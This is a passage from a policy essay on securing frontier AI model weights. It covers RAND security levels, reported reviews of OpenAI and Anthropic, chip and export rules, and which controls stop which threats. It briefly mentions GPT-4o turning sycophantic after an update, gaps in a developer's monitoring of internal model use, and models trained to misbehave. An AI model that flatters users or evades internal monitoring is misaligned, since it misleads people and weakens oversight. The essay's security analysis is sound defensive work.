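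The experts disagreed even more about the top levels in general. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND's levels are therefore organised expert opinion. A company can use them to find gaps in its security, but not to measure the probability of theft.

### The security reviews of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

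Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report. The objection is reasonable, because an outsider can easily miss both defences and weaknesses. But Anthropic had already conceded in its August risk report that its current safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or state hackers using chains of previously unknown flaws. It added that no frontier developer could stop them.

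Earlier estimates by outsiders are similar. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and working towards SL3. She co-leads a group of about 40 people across the industry who want American developers to have the option of SL5 within three years. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, put the companies at roughly SL3. It noted that Anthropic had also adopted some measures close to SL4, such as running only approved programs and limiting outgoing data.

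AI companies are trying to improve their security. SL4 calls for security staff with experience of intelligence agencies, and Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that the companies have been recruiting from those agencies. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could do much more and should be "required to".

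### The price of SL4 and SL5

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security agencies. Some SL5 measures could take years to develop. Even SL4 sacrifices much more productivity and convenience than the levels below it. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), Rosen said that better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information. These steps could slow the development of new models.

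Anthropic describes its own attempts to isolate its networks in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. It postponed part of that work to concentrate on ordinary improvements across the company, most of which it hopes to finish by July 2027. By October it had built prototype isolated environments and was running its usual work in them to measure the loss in productivity, though the roadmap gives no figure. It planned to run some inference in isolation soon, but had given less attention to the corresponding physical security.

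Thiergart thinks the government's usual methods would suit AI companies badly. Much of their technical staff is not American, and security clearances take too long. Dividing secrets into small compartments would reduce productivity too much, and few engineers would move to a data centre in the desert. She also considers it an open question whether a developer could keep running inference under SL5. If it couldn't, SL5 would be affordable only for models that earn no money from customers.

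As a rough calculation, suppose that stricter security slows a developer's research by 10 per cent for a year, delaying it by 1.2 months, and that a rival nine months behind could catch up by stealing the weights. The security would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of theft that year by more than 1.2 ÷ 9, or about 13 percentage points. This leaves out the harm to everyone else if someone misuses the model, which would justify accepting a longer delay. It also leaves out competitors, who gain 1.2 months on the developer if they don't adopt the same security. For both reasons, developers are likely to adopt too little security voluntarily, which supports Neuberger's call for a requirement.

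*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes protecting the riskiest internal models first. They include models without safeguards, which companies use for testing, and models that researchers have trained to misbehave. Some are also more capable than anything on sale. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was using an unreleased model heavily for programming and other internal work, and had no plans to sell it. Isolating such a model would not interrupt service to customers, although it would inconvenience the researchers who rely on it. An unreleased model is also worth the most to a thief, so protecting these models first seems sensible.

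### Reasons not to spend everything on weights

A thief needs chips to use stolen weights on a large scale, the stolen model becomes outdated within months, and a model nearly as good may already be free. Inference can also become the larger part of the cost, and Ord argues that stealing the weights then saves less. A rival can gain some of the same abilities through distillation, without access to the weights. Weight security therefore mainly preserves the gap between the best private model and the best free one.

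GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on a network where GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, which suggests that a gap of a few months can still matter. An attacker with only the older model's abilities would have been much less dangerous to a well-defended company. The argument from free substitutes is strongest for older models and routine tasks, and weakest just after a large jump in a dangerous skill.

A better reason for spreading the money is that other secrets may help a rival for longer. Thiergart points out that a valuable research idea can fit into a few lines of code. A transfer limit that delays a terabyte for 200 days would let those lines through in a fraction of a second. Stolen research can also be dangerous by itself. Mehta reports that American officials said both companies had developed software able to break certain encryption standards. An enemy who stole that software would not need the model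 that helped create it.

Many defences protect more than weights. Tighter control of staff access, suppliers and networks also makes it harder to steal code and research notes or to sabotage a training run. Thiergart expects sabotage to become a greater worry if Chinese developers catch up, because a rival with an equally good model gains little by stealing but may gain a lot by delaying its competitor. Measures that rely on the weight file's size or on how the model is stored protect only the weights.

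### Rules on exporting and protecting weights

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department introduced a rule requiring licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open one. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would withdraw the rule. It said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with other countries.

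The rule would have governed legal transfers, for example to a foreign data centre, so it could have kept copies out of badly protected places but could not have stopped a hacker in California from stealing the weights. Its threshold was also weak because, as Ord notes, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if its user used 10,000 times as much compute for inference.

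The EU's AI Act requires protection more directly. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to adequately protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, under which they state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and criminals. The code exempts a model that is less capable than one anyone can download, much as the American rule did. Both exemptions reflect how little the public gains from guarding a model's weights once people can get a better model for free.

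A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a description of how they secure unreleased weights, but it lets them choose the level of security. Federal commitments are voluntary. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due a month later. None of these measures explicitly requires protection against foreign states.

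China proposed its own controls in October 2026. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a draft list of 23 technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not selling access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology that is already public is exempt. Like the withdrawn American rule, the draft treats handing over a model as riskier than letting foreigners use it remotely.

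### Rules on chips

Export rules on chips long had a gap because Chinese developers could rent Nvidia chips in other countries instead of importing them. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows it. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if the data centre using them supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies.

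*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely. A developer's newest model is on average half a release cycle old, so lengthening the cycle from six months to twelve would add about three months to its average age. This worst case may not happen, but an increase of that size would nearly double the four-month lag that Edwards and Emberson found for open models.

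Such a delay also makes closed models more attractive to steal, because a stolen copy keeps its advantage for longer if free models fall further behind. The thief would have fewer chips to run it on, but a state could still use a few thousand copies for its most important work. Stricter chip rules are therefore a reason to improve weight security, and they can't replace it.

### Which control stops which threat

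The cells below give what each control can stop when it works.

| Threat | Weight security | Chip and remote-access rules | Limits on outputs | Restricted release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single attack | Unfiltered use of the best private models | Almost nothing, since a few rented chips are enough | Many attempts through customer accounts | Use of the newest model by unvetted customers |
| Mass surveillance or large cyber operations | Secret use of the best private models | Operations that need a great many copies | Operations that the developer notices | Open purchase of the strongest hacking skills |
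| Commercial rivalry | Sale of an identical model by someone who paid nothing to train it | Fast training and large services in the restricted country | Some distillation | Distillation of the newest model, along with most of its sales |
| Faster AI research by a rival state | Use of unreleased models as researchers | Large experiments and training runs | Some distillation, but little everyday help with code | Early help from the newest model |
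| Examples of rules | EU AI Act; California's law; export rules on models (American, withdrawn; Chinese, draft) | American rule of November 2026 | EU duty to reduce serious risks; company policy | Mostly company policy |

Chip rules do almost nothing to stop a single attack. Weight security and filters help more, but only when the attack requires skills that open models lack. The attacker who reportedly broke into South Korean banks used an open DeepSeek model, which none of the four controls could have made unavailable.

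Limits on outputs seem to work reasonably well on hosted models. Anthropic's September threat report describes cyber operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, all of which used its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, which have stronger safeguards. However, it can count only the misuse it detects. Attackers may also have chosen less protected models, including other companies', so the safeguards could have moved some attacks elsewhere without preventing them.

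Surveillance on a national scale depends more on chips than on frontier weights, because much of the work is reading and sorting huge numbers of messages, and an open model may be good enough for that. For cyber operations, weight security matters as well as chip rules, because a better model can succeed where thousands of copies of a weaker one fail.

The threat of lawsuits already does much to deter commercial rivals from stealing weights. It is much weaker against a company whose own government protects it, and weaker still against distillation, because the victim has to prove what went into someone else's training data. Restricting release works better against distillation, but the developer loses the income it was trying to protect.

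The case for using several controls together is strongest against a rival state that wants to speed up its AI research. Stolen weights would give the state models that are better at AI research, and chips would let it test the ideas they produce. Filters can do little to stop this, because a request for help with training code looks the same whether it comes from a student or a state laboratory.

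Restricted release mainly delays attackers' access to a model. In August 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking skills. During such a delay, selected defenders can use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers can buy access to it. But someone who stole the weights would escape both the delay and the filters, so restricted release and output limits depend on weight security. Of the four controls, only chip rules still restrain someone who already has the weights.

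### The cost of relying on infrastructure

If developers keep their weights closed and governments restrict chips, a few companies will decide who may use the most capable AI, at what price and for what purposes. Azoulay and colleagues expected the assets around a model to keep the market concentrated, and they favour giving other companies and researchers shared access to infrastructure. This could mean public computing centres, or terms that require large providers to serve smaller competitors fairly.

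Public computing can help more than its size suggests. Britain's Isambard-AI, a supercomputer for researchers that opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, less than 2 per cent of the number of H100s that Meta planned to have by the end of 2024. It could not keep up with today's frontier, but it could run about 340 copies of a system that needs sixteen chips, more than enough for universities to study a large open model. DeepSeek's V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, which the whole machine could supply in about three weeks if its chips were equally fast.

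A criminal could apply for time on shared chips, but the operator can check who its users are, watch for suspicious work and close accounts. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't do any of this for people who run the model on their own hardware. When an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, OpenAI restored the old version within days. It could not do the same with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. An owner can also widen hosted access later if a model proves safe, but it can't undo publication. This is a good reason to start with hosted access for a model that has new and dangerous capabilities, and to publish the weights only once comparable models are freely available or defenders have caught up.

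Hosted access still leaves the developer with considerable power. It can raise prices, withdraw a model that others depend on, or refuse whole countries, as Anthropic does with China. It can also keep its best model for itself. Outsiders then have to trust the company's internal checks, which have gaps. According to the commentary on Anthropic's August risk report, the company's offline monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters. Anthropic has promised a policy proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies. These evaluators could check how a company uses its unreleased models without making the weights easier to steal, but they would not limit what it charges.

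Concentration also has a security benefit, because a government can inspect five companies more easily than five hundred. But each of the five becomes a more valuable target, and a single break-in could expose a model on which much of the economy depends. Shared computing for research and smaller firms seems worth its modest risk, especially with checks on users. Sharing the weights of the most capable models is harder to justify while they are well ahead of any free model, though this objection weakens as the lead shrinks.
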